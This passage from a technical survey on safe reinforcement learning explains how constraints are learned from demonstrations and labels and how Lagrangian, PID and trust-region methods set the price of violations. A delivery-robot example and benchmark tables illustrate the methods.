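Yang and colleagues point out that filters are difficult to run in real time on humanoid robots, which have limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own state. A policy that works without its filter would therefore be useful. In their navigation test, though, removing the filter raised the best policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so a robot that can run its filter reliably is safer keeping it, even if its policy has learned most of the constraint.

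## Constraint models: learning what is forbidden

Every critic and filter described so far needs somebody to define failure. When nobody can, as with the rule that the delivery robot must not frighten pedestrians, a constraint model learns the definition from examples. It assesses present behaviour and does not predict what will follow. If the robot speeds along an empty street towards a crowded corner, a good constraint model outputs no violation, because there is nobody to frighten yet, while a good safety critic outputs a high risk. A critic trained on the constraint model's outputs also learns any errors in them.

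The examples may be demonstrations by an expert who already obeys the rule, or recorded behaviour that somebody has labelled safe or unsafe.

### Learning from what an expert avoids

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from expert demonstrations. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with two bridges in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator contains no lion, so a policy trained there for speed takes the lower bridge. The expert takes the upper bridge even though it earns less reward in the simulator, which suggests that a constraint rules out the lower one.

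The method turns this inference into a loop:

1. Train a policy to collect as much reward as possible under the constraints found so far. In the first round there are none.
2. Compare the policy's behaviour with the expert's.
3. Mark as forbidden what the policy does and the expert avoids.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

One round of constraint learning is often not enough, because a policy barred from its best shortcut takes the next best one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a small grid, where the policy finds a second shortcut that the expert also avoids.

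The loop needs a known reward because a constraint and a preference can produce the same behavior. Someone who takes a longer route may be avoiding a lion or may like the view, and the route alone fits both explanations. Most methods therefore take the reward as given and infer only the constraint. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) instead infers both, splitting what it learns into a task reward and a remaining part that can carry over to other tasks.

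### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the comparison between policy and expert a precise form. They assume that an expert usually, but not always, picks behaviour with a high reward. If $\tau$ is a trajectory (the states and actions of one run), $R(\tau)$ its total reward and $C$ a set of constraints, then

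$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}\;\mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ obeys } C]}{Z(C)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how closely the expert follows the reward, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all the trajectories that $C$ permits. The best constraint set is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Since the demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, a constraint can raise their probability only by shrinking $Z(C)$. The best set therefore rules out as much of the expert's otherwise likely behaviour as it can, while permitting every demonstration:

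$$C^* = \arg\max_C \; P_0(\text{trajectories that } C \text{ rules out}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C \text{ permits every demonstration}$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability with no constraints. In the delivery robot example without the random failures, the bridge has a reward of 10 and the detour 6, as before. A new route, a muddy footpath, has a reward of 2, and $\beta$ is 1. An expert takes the detour on every trip.

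| What $C$ forbids | Probability of a detour |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.8% |
| the footpath | 1.8% |
| the bridge | 98.2% |
| the bridge and the footpath | 100% |

Forbidding the bridge explains nearly everything, but forbidding the footpath as well fits slightly better. This problem is general, because under the formula the best fit always comes from forbidding everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, each time choosing the one that rules out the most remaining probability. They stop when the next constraint would reduce the mismatch between predicted and demonstrated behaviour by less than a threshold, which they set to 0.1 in their main examples. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Forbidding the bridge reduces it by 4.0 and adding the footpath reduces it by only another 0.018, so the search stops after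 the bridge.

If the owners had forbidden the footpath, the search would miss the ban. It similarly missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left in a simulated grid world with 100 demonstrations, because an expert heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move anyway. Missing a ban does no harm until a new task makes the forbidden move worthwhile.

Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The search found the obstacle, but it marked only some of the cells the obstacle covered and also three cells outside it.

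#### From a list to a neural network

A program can't list every state of a simulated robot with 113 state variables, so Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network. Its output $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ is near 1 for permitted behaviour and near 0 for forbidden behaviour, and $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the outputs along a trajectory. The gradient of the likelihood is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

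Training raises the network's output $\zeta_\theta$ on expert trajectories and lowers it on the current policy's trajectories. Where the two behave alike, these effects cancel. An extra term favours outputs near 1 to discourage unnecessary constraints. In each round, the policy trains with $1 - \zeta_\theta$ as its cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier.

The demonstrations came from simulated experts. Two of the test robots moved backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade the region more than 3 units behind the origin. Policies trained with the learned constraint matched the expert, as did a variant of an established imitation method.

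The methods' results differed when the researchers gave the constraint learned from a four-legged robot to two new agents, a point rewarded for moving in a circle and the same robot with two legs disabled. Both agents reached expert-level reward only with the constraint from the inverse method. With the other methods' constraints, they committed no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, probably because those constraints forbade too much.

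Both methods assume a hard constraint, one that no demonstration breaks. The delivery robot's best policy under a failure limit of 0.05 crossed the bridge on 21% of trips. If an expert did the same, some demonstrations would cross the bridge, so neither method could forbid it. Liu and colleagues describe later methods for soft constraints, which cap an expected cost, and for random environments, small datasets and groups of experts. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) deals with experts with different goals by separating their shared constraints from their individual preferences.

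#### Imagining the violations

A practical drawback of the loop is that, in its early rounds, the policy has to break the unknown rule for the comparison to reveal anything. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by simulating the violations. Its method, CF-KKT, first learns from the demonstrations how the system moves. It then takes short stretches of expert behaviour, adds random changes to the actions and predicts the results. If a changed version would earn more reward than the original, including the estimated value of the state it ends in, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

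An optimal expert would have used any permitted improvement. Zhang and colleagues prove that a better alternative must break the constraint at some step if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions and values are exact. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice. If the expert overlooked a faster permitted route, that route would look forbidden. The proof doesn't show which step breaks the constraint, so training raises the average violation score over the whole stretch.

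A second part of the training loss uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints. At such an optimum, any small change that would increase the reward must violate a constraint that is already at its limit, so the demonstrations contain some information about where the limits lie.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the forbidden areas CF-KKT learned and the true ones averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from recorded behaviour that could include violations, scored 0.425. A planner using CF-KKT's maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the planner spent 0% to 6% of its time there, because the controller sometimes cut corners. On five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE,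 but it earned less reward on some of them.

Learning a constraint is easier when its form is known. In a simulated robot task where only the boundary's position was unknown, a related method used a single demonstration to estimate it at −2.98, close to the true value of −3. For another robot with the same true boundary, the method estimated −2.05, which forbids a strip that is safe.

### Why demonstrations don't settle the rule

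Several rules explain equally well why an expert always takes the detour. The bridge may be out of bounds, or the expert may refuse any trip with a failure risk above some limit. The detour has a risk of 0.01 and the bridge 0.20, so any limit from 0.01 up to just below 0.20 would lead to the same choice. If engineers repair the bridge and its risk falls within the limit, the expert could cross it under the second rule but not under the first.

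| Inferred rule | Bridge risk 0.20 | Repaired to 0.05 | Repaired to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the bridge | detour | detour | detour |
| No trip with a risk above 0.01 | detour | detour | bridge |
| No trip with a risk above 0.10 | detour | bridge | bridge |

Recording a thousand more detours would not help, because all three rules predict them perfectly. A preference for small constraints doesn't help either, since before the repair each rule forbids the same single choice. Which rule the model learns then depends on the inputs the designer gives it. A network that receives only the robot's position can learn only a rule about places. In the transfer to the point robot, Anwar and colleagues gave the network only position, and the true constraint happened to be a rule about places.

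The same demonstrations also fit a penalty for crossing the bridge. A 5-point penalty reduces the bridge's reward to 5, below the detour's 6, so the robot takes the detour. If roadworks then reduce the detour's reward to 4, the robot crosses the bridge under the penalty but still takes the detour under the constraint. Liu and colleagues give a similar example to show that learned constraints and learned rewards generalise differently. Whether the constraint or the penalty is right depends on what the expert was trying to avoid.

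*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) describes the ambiguity by defining a set of feasible constraints. It studies how the expert's policy and the environment affect this set, and gives exploration methods with bounds on the number of samples they need. Better exploration makes the estimate of the set more accurate, but it can't distinguish between two constraints that both belong to the set.

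Results on transfer are more precise for learned rewards than for learned constraints. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that one expert's behaviour can at best identify the reward up to certain adjustments that leave that behaviour unchanged. Exact transfer across a full range of new environments requires identifying the reward up to a constant. If the experts are only approximately optimal, the learned reward can do very badly in a new environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that a reward learned while ignoring the expert's known constraints may fail once those constraints no longer apply. These theorems are about rewards, so they apply to constraint models only by analogy.

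More varied demonstrations can narrow down the possible constraints. If an expert avoids a bridge on one trip but crosses it on an urgent errand, the constraint can't be "never use the bridge". *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) looks for a single constraint that explains an expert's behaviour on several tasks. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the same approach to learn a barrier function, which had to be written by hand in CBF-RL.

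The learner can also request specific demonstrations. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal states where a new demonstration should most reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the delivery robot example, the learner could usefully request a trip past a different bridge with a failure risk of 0.05. If the expert crosses it, the limit must be at least 0.05. If not, the limit is probably lower, or the expert avoids all bridges.

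### Learning from labels on whole runs

Recognising bad behaviour is often easier than demonstrating good behaviour, especially with a complicated robot. A person can watch a recording and label it unsafe without identifying which moment made it so. Language model developers use a related approach when they train cost models on human judgements of text.

#### Rules that depend on history

Some violations are invisible in any single moment. A robot that stays two metres behind a pedestrian looks harmless in each frame, but following the same person for five minutes would frighten them. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a model for rules of this kind. It is a recurrent network, which carries a summary $h_t$ of the past from one step to the next. At each step it outputs a probability that the behaviour is safe, and the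 probability for the whole run is the product:

$$\log P(\text{run is safe}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log P(\text{safe at } t \mid s_t, h_t, a_t)$$

One very low value marks the whole run as unsafe. The model trains on a safe or unsafe label for each run or part of a run. The policy and the safety critic also receive $h_t$, so the agent can act differently after a risky stretch.

The designer asks for at least 90% of runs to be safe. The algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to optimise, a limit on the average of $\log P$. If the model assigns $P = 1$ to safe runs and $P = 0.0001$ to unsafe ones, this condition permits only about 1.1% of runs to be unsafe, instead of 10%. The stricter condition seems useful, because a version that enforced the 90% condition directly missed the target on all seven robot tasks.

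Low and Kumar tested rules such as a cap on a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps. A Python script labelled about 400,000 runs per task. The runs came from an agent trained without constraints, so collecting them involved many violations. The models classified 97% to 99% of runs correctly, and the resulting policies met the 90% target when checked against the true rule. An agent that did not receive $h_t$ did worse on three tasks but fairly well on most of the others, perhaps because the current state often contains information about the past. The study did not train an agent on the true rule for comparison, so it is unknown how much having to learn the rule affected performance.

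#### TraCeS: finding the steps at fault

Low and Kumar (2025) made that comparison in *TRACES*. Their method, TraCeS, learns from labels on runs without being given the cost of any step or the limit on the total cost. The labels don't determine the costs and the limit separately, because a run with a total cost of 20 under a limit of 25 is exactly as safe as one with a total of 30 under a limit of 35.

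TraCeS instead estimates how the probability of being safe changes as the run unfolds. The score for each step is a ratio:

$$\hat P^{\Delta}_t = \frac{\hat P(\text{safe up to step } t)}{\hat P(\text{safe up to step } t-1)}$$

If the probability goes 0.98, 0.98, 0.49, 0.49, the scores are 0.98, 1, 0.5 and 1. Their product is 0.49, the probability for the whole run, and the low score shows that the probability halved at step 3. The method assumes that a run can't become safer again after a violation. The logarithms of the scores add up over time, so a standard Lagrangian algorithm can treat them as costs.

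In 12 simulated tasks, a script labelled a run unsafe when its true cost exceeded 25. The model first trained on existing recordings, then received labels for a further 2,600 to 8,800 runs per task, mainly those with the least certain predictions. Labelling that many runs would be a lot of work for a person. The table compares TraCeS on five of the tasks with the separate estimates and with a Lagrangian agent that was given the true cost and limit.

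| Task | True cost known: reward / cost | Separate estimates: reward / cost | TraCeS: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 40.2 / 22.7 | 41.1 / 19.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 |
| DroneRun | 459 / 33.2 | 446 / 18.1 | 440 / 13.6 |

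TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. The separate estimates failed to do so on seven, and even the agent with the true cost failed on five. On 11 tasks, TraCeS earned 79% to 99% of that agent's reward, and on Hopper it earned more. The agent with the true cost limits the average, while TraCeS limits the share of runs that go over 25, so the comparison is not exact. This difference can't fully explain the gap in reward, because on five tasks, including HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the agent with the true cost earned more reward and had a lower cost.

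The step scores reflect how the script assigned labels. The model assigned little blame to stretches where no cost occurred, but most of the blame to the few steps just after the total passed 25. The 25 costs before that point were just as large and contributed just as much to the violation. The scores therefore show roughly when a run became unacceptable under the script's rule, and are a less reliable guide to when the harm occurred.

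### Learning a rule that people can read

A neural constraint model is hard to inspect. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, learn a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. The designer supplies a template with blanks. For the delivery robot, this could be "always stay more than $c$ metres from pedestrians", with $c$ unknown. The logic also measures how comfortably a run satisfies the rule:

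$$\rho = \min_t\,(d_t - c)$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest pedestrian. If the distances on a run are 3.1, 1.4 and 2.2 metres, then $\rho$ is 0.4 for $c = 1$ and −0.6 for $c = 2$. The run satisfies the first rule and violates the second, so a label on this run gives the system information about $c$.

The process starts with a few runs labelled safe and a few labelled unsafe. A search method called Bayesian optimisation looks for values that make the rule fit the labels, trying those likely to fit well or whose fit is most uncertain. A Lagrangian algorithm trains a policy under the resulting rule. A human expert then labels new runs by that policy, and the cycle repeats with the larger dataset. The expert therefore judges behaviour produced under the current rule, where errors in the rule would show.

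Yifru and Baheri report that the learned values were close to the true ones and that performance closely matched that of an agent with full knowledge of the constraints. The system can learn only rules that fit the template, so if the template mentions only distance, no amount of labelling will produce a rule about noise. *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023) presents an earlier version that uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for the formula itself. The paper tests this version in grid worlds and gives theorems on convergence and on how far the learned policy can be from the best one.

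## Outer loops: update rules that set the price of a violation

A cost function, whether hand-written or learned, marks violations but doesn't determine how much reward an agent should give up to avoid one. An outer loop can learn this tradeoff during training. Most outer loops adjust the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for each violation. Others tune how fast that penalty changes, the starting point for a safety critic's learning, or the weights of a network that overrides the policy.

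### From a limit to a price

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of a policy, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the cost limit. The Lagrangian combines them, with a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on each unit of cost above the limit:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

An opponent who chooses $\lambda$ to minimize $L$ can lower $L$ without bound by raising $\lambda$ if the policy breaks the limit. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the reward unchanged. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit.

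Algorithms usually solve the problem in the reverse order, known as the dual problem. They find the best policy for each price, then look for the price at which that policy's value of $L$ is lowest. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $d - J_C(\pi)$, so a downhill step of size $\eta$ gives the update

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[\lambda_k + \eta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big)\big]_+$$

The price rises when measured cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost is below it, but the bracket keeps the price from going negative. The designer chose both the cost function and the limit, so the outer loop scores the policy entirely by the designer's standard.

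For the delivery robot with a failure limit of 0.05, taking the bridge on a share $p$ of trips gives

$$L = 6 + 0.04\lambda + p\,(4 - 0.19\lambda)$$

As before, the robot always takes the bridge when the price is below about 21.05 and always takes the detour when it is above. This tie price also equals the reward gained per unit of permitted failure probability, since each extra percentage point of permitted failure added about 0.21 in reward.

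With a step size of 50, a round on the bridge raises the price by $50 \times 0.15 = 7.5$, and a round on the detour lowers it by $50 \times 0.04 = 2$. The table assumes that the robot retrains fully after each price change and that the system measures failure rates exactly.

| Round | Price | Best route | Failure rate | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | bridge | 0.20 | +7.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | bridge | 0.20 | +7.5 |
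| 3 | 15 | bridge | 0.20 | +7.5 |
| 4 | 22.5 | detour | 0.01 | −2 |
| 5 | 20.5 | bridge | 0.20 | +7.5 |
| 6 | 28 | detour | 0.01 | −2 |

From round 5, the penalty for a violation repeats in a 19-round cycle. The robot takes the bridge in four of those rounds, or 21% of the time, which is the best mix under the limit. But none of the individual policies is the one the designer wanted. If training stops on a bridge round, the robot fails four times as often as the limit allows, and if it stops on a detour round, most of the allowance goes unused.

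Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the long-run average of such a sequence meets the limit and comes close to the best reward. They stress that this does not allow a designer to stop at some round and keep that round's policy. They also describe the multiplier as a kind of memory. If the price starts at zero and the bracket never changes an update, the price equals the step size times the total excess cost so far. The robot's price never passes 28.5, so after 100 rounds its average failure rate exceeds the limit by at most $28.5/(50 \times 100)$, or about 0.006.

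A smaller step size tightens the guarantee on reward but prolongs the early violations. With a step size of 1, the robot would spend its first 141 rounds on the bridge.

Storing every policy in the sequence and drawing one at random for each trip gives a usable policy, but this is impractical for large networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the price to the policy as an input, train it for a range of prices and keep updating the price after deployment. In a simulated task, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The outer loop kept adjusting the price, so the agent changed its behaviour whenever it fell behind on a region. All 100 test runs met every requirement over 200,000 steps each.

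### What a zero duality gap guarantees

Reversing the order of the problem could in principle change its answer. The difference between the two answers is the duality gap. For the robot, the best value of $L$ at each price is

$$\max_p L = \begin{cases} 10 - 0.15\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 21.05 \\ 6 + 0.04\lambda & \text{if } \lambda > 21.05 \end{cases}$$

Its lowest point, about 6.84, equals the best expected reward under the limit, so the gap is zero. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for any CMDP if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition).

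The proof shows that the best expected reward is a concave function of the cost limit. For any two policies and any weighting, there is a third policy whose expected reward and cost are the weighted averages of theirs. The best reward at an intermediate limit is therefore at least the corresponding average of the best rewards at the two ends. Concavity and Slater's condition together imply that the duality gap is zero.

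The theorem guarantees that some price gives the right value, but training at that price may not find the right policy. At a price of 21.05, for instance, all mixtures of the robot's routes still tie. The theorem also assumes that the agent may use any policy, including random ones. If the robot had to choose the same route every time, its best permitted reward would be 6, but the dual problem would still give 6.84, leaving a gap of 0.84.

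Neural networks fall between these cases. Suppose that the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within a total difference of $\epsilon$ in every state. The value of the dual problem then falls short of the best reward by at most

$$\big(B_0 + \|\lambda^*\|_1\, B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ bounds the reward per step, $B$ bounds rewards and costs alike, and $\lambda^*$ holds the best prices for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With both bounds at 1, a price of 21, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 22, when the largest possible total reward is 100. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that common policy networks cannot approximate every distribution, because they output only a mean and sometimes a variance. A network that outputs a bell curve over steering angles, for example, can't turn left on 21% of trips and right on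 the rest without often steering down the middle.

In a test of the theory, an agent on a small grid with two bridges had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact search found the best policy for each price of a violation, the duality gap fell effectively to zero. With only one learning step per price, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. When the policy had to treat each large block of the grid as one state, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent never learned a successful route.

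The result also depends on knowing which environment the limit applies to. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies policies that must work across a range of transition probabilities. It gives an example with a positive duality gap, and the gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. So a designer who wants the delivery robot to meet its limit for any bridge failure rate between 0.15 and 0.25 can't rely on the 2019 theorem.

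### Separate time scales

Retraining the policy fully after every price change would be too slow, so most systems update the policy and the price together. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, give conditions under which this works. Their method, RCPO, trains the policy on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$, while the outer loop measures the original constraint directly. If $\eta_1(k)$ is the step size for the price at step $k$ and $\eta_2(k)$ the step size for the policy, the main requirement is

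$$\frac{\eta_1(k)}{\eta_2(k)} \to 0$$

For example, $\eta_1 = 1/k$ and $\eta_2 = 1/k^{2/3}$ satisfy this. The price eventually changes so slowly that it is effectively fixed during policy updates. The critic must learn faster still so that its estimates keep up with the policy.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, though not necessarily the best such policy. The proof assumes that a policy trained only to reduce the penalty signal would never get stuck violating the constraint. That assumption is plausible for a cap on motor torque, because a robot can always stay under the cap by applying no torque.

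"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its method, RCPO, on six simulated robots, with average torque limited to 25% to prolong motor life. It compares RCPO with using no penalty and with a fixed penalty of 0.1.

| Robot | No penalty: torque / reward | Fixed penalty: torque / reward | RCPO: torque / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% / 94 | 32.8% / 17 | 24.0% / 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6% / 3,364 | 13.6% / 824 | 25.2% / 592 |
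| Hopper | 31.5% / 2,611 | 15.7% / 866 | 26.0% / 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% / 617 | 28.5% / 1,152 | 24.3% / 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% / 2,990 | 13.9% / −0.4 | 26.7% / 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7% / 1,313 | 16.6% / 1,012 | 15.2% / 1,032 |

The same fixed penalty left two robots above the limit and stopped HalfCheetah from running. RCPO got all six robots within the limit or less than two percentage points above it. On Walker2d, however, the agent with no penalty already met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as RCPO.

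If the price rises slowly, the policy can break the limit many times during training before the price is high enough to matter. Problems also arise when the policy responds late to the price. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues updated policy and price together on a three-state problem, one price passed its switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The price kept rising in between, which made the later correction larger.

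Old data can have a similar effect. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that learns from stored experience. Updating the multiplier very often on a large sample, much of it from earlier policies, made the multiplier overshoot and kept it from settling. Using only fresh experience avoids this, but it requires collecting more data or accepting noisier cost estimates.

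### Damping the price

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the swings with control theory. The standard update is an integral controller, which responds to accumulated error. The price keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even when cost is already falling, so it peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does.

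The delivery robot shows the problem in its purest form. Let the robot adjust its share of bridge trips gradually, following the slope of $L$, while the price follows the excess cost at a rate $\alpha$:

$$\dot p = 4 - 0.19\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\,(0.19p - 0.04)$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot p = -0.0361\,\alpha\,(p - 0.21)$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so the share oscillates around 0.21 and never settles. In many problems the curvature of the reward and the cost damps the oscillation somewhat, but here both are linear in $p$.

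Stooke and colleagues add a term proportional to the current excess. In the equations, this adds $\beta$ times the rate of change of cost to $\dot\lambda$, and the result becomes

$$\ddot p = -0.0361\,\alpha\,(p - 0.21) - 0.0361\,\beta\,\dot p$$

The new term adds damping, and the share settles at 0.21. The designer then has a single policy that reaches the limit without exceeding it, provided the policy can represent the mixture.

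The full method, PID Lagrangian, also reacts to increases in cost:

$$\lambda = \big[K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big]_+$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the accumulated excess, $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost (or zero if cost fell), and the designer chooses the three gains. Suppose $K_P = 100$, $K_I = 50$, $K_D = 100$, the accumulated excess so far is 0.30, and the failure limit is 0.05. If the measured failure rate jumps from 0.04 to 0.08, the price becomes $3 + 16.5 + 4 = 23.5$. If the rate then returns to 0.04, the price drops to 15. An integral controller would have set prices of 16.5 and 16, barely reacting to either change.

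In OpenAI's Safety Gym, the standard method made costs oscillate or recover slowly from overshoot in most environments. Adding a proportional term reduced violations across a wide range of settings while keeping rewards high. A very large integral gain also removed the oscillations, but it made the price jump between extremes and lowered reward. The derivative term kept costs from overshooting the limit in a task with a four-legged robot.

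The right price also depends on the units of reward. If the delivery robot's rewards were ten times larger, the tie price would be 210.5, and the old gains would be ten times too small. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. With this correction, learning was nearly identical when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID Lagrangian and a standard Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. Smoother control of the average cost also does not necessarily prevent the worst episodes. On a task where a car had to reach a goal, the PID version lowered the average cost from 16.7 to 13.7 at the same reward, but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded rose from 64 to 83.

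### Building the limit into each policy update

Some methods have no slowly adjusted price. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, searches a neighbourhood of the current policy, called a trust region, for the highest-reward policy that meets the limit. If no policy there meets it, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as possible.

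*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows how recovery steps can trap an agent. In its example, the agent has to enter a second state to earn a reward, and one of the two actions available there is harmful. The ideal agent always enters and then chooses the harmless action. If the initial policy enters 30% of the time and the cost limit is zero, CPO never raises this probability, because entering more often also raises the immediate risk of harm. The agent therefore earns at most 30% of the reward that a perfectly safe policy could earn.

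SB-TRPO asks less of each update. If $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost available within the trust region, the new policy must satisfy

$$J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big)$$

and otherwise maximises reward. The designer sets the safety bias $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 20, the lowest available cost is 12 and $\beta$ is 0.75, the update must cut cost by at least 6. A bias of 1 gives back CPO. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact version reaches the lowest possible cost and, if $\beta$ is below 1, the best reward available at that cost.

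The algorithm computes one update that raises reward as fast as possible and another that lowers cost as fast as possible, then takes a weighted average of the two. For example, if cost must fall by 6, and the reward update would raise it by 2 while the cost update would lower it by 8, the cost update gets 80% of the weight.

A third approach keeps the penalty rate fixed but applies it only to the part of expected cost above the limit. For the robot, any rate above 21.05 makes the 21% mix the best policy, which a fine on every failure could not do. The designer still has to choose a high enough rate. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that penalties of this kind make training unstable because they switch on abruptly at the limit. They replace the penalty with a smooth curve that also gives a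 small bonus for staying below the limit:

$$\text{penalty}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the excess cost, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With a rate of 30 and $\alpha = 0.01$, the delivery robot's best policy would cross the bridge on about 19% of trips, slightly below the optimum. With $\alpha = 1$, the bonus would outweigh the extra reward, and the robot would never cross. The curve therefore has to suit the scale of the costs.

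#### Results on Safety Gymnasium

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten earlier methods on Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. Depending on the task, the benchmark's cost function counts touching or moving hazards, leaving a marked area or exceeding a speed limit. Researchers often allow a cost of 25 per episode, but this study set the limit to zero. The table gives average reward, average cost and the share of episodes with no violation. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a multiplier to PPO and TRPO, two standard learning algorithms.

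| Method | Car circling inside a boundary: reward / cost / safe episodes | Simple robot reaching a goal among hazards: reward / cost / safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 0.28 / 99% | 2.4 / 18 / 68% |
| CPO | 0.96 / 0.98 / 99% | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 / 18 / 81% | 0.11 / 17 / 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 / 22 / 86% | 2.8 / 42 / 47% |
| RCPO | 11 / 13 / 90% | 0.0 / 12 / 85% |
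| PID Lagrangian | 1.3 / 27 / 91% | −2.3 / 17 / 81% |

CPO's high safety came partly from avoiding the task. Videos show its car moving back and forth near the centre of the circle. Its rewards on the goal task were negative because the benchmark deducts reward for moving away from the goal. SB-TRPO earned much more reward on both tasks but violated the constraints in about a third of the goal episodes. None of the 11 methods kept more than 88% of the goal episodes free of violations.

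A limit of zero puts multiplier methods at a disadvantage. Cost can't be negative, so the standard update can never lower the price. If the delivery robot had a limit of zero, even a round on the detour would raise the price by 0.5. Slater's condition also fails, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The comparison therefore shows how these methods handle strict safety rather than the limits they were designed for.

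The earlier methods still did poorly when allowed a cost of 15. On the easier tasks, they used the allowance and became much less safe, with little gain in reward. Multiplier methods were similarly inconsistent in Rao and colleagues' 2026 tests.

### Learning how to adjust the price

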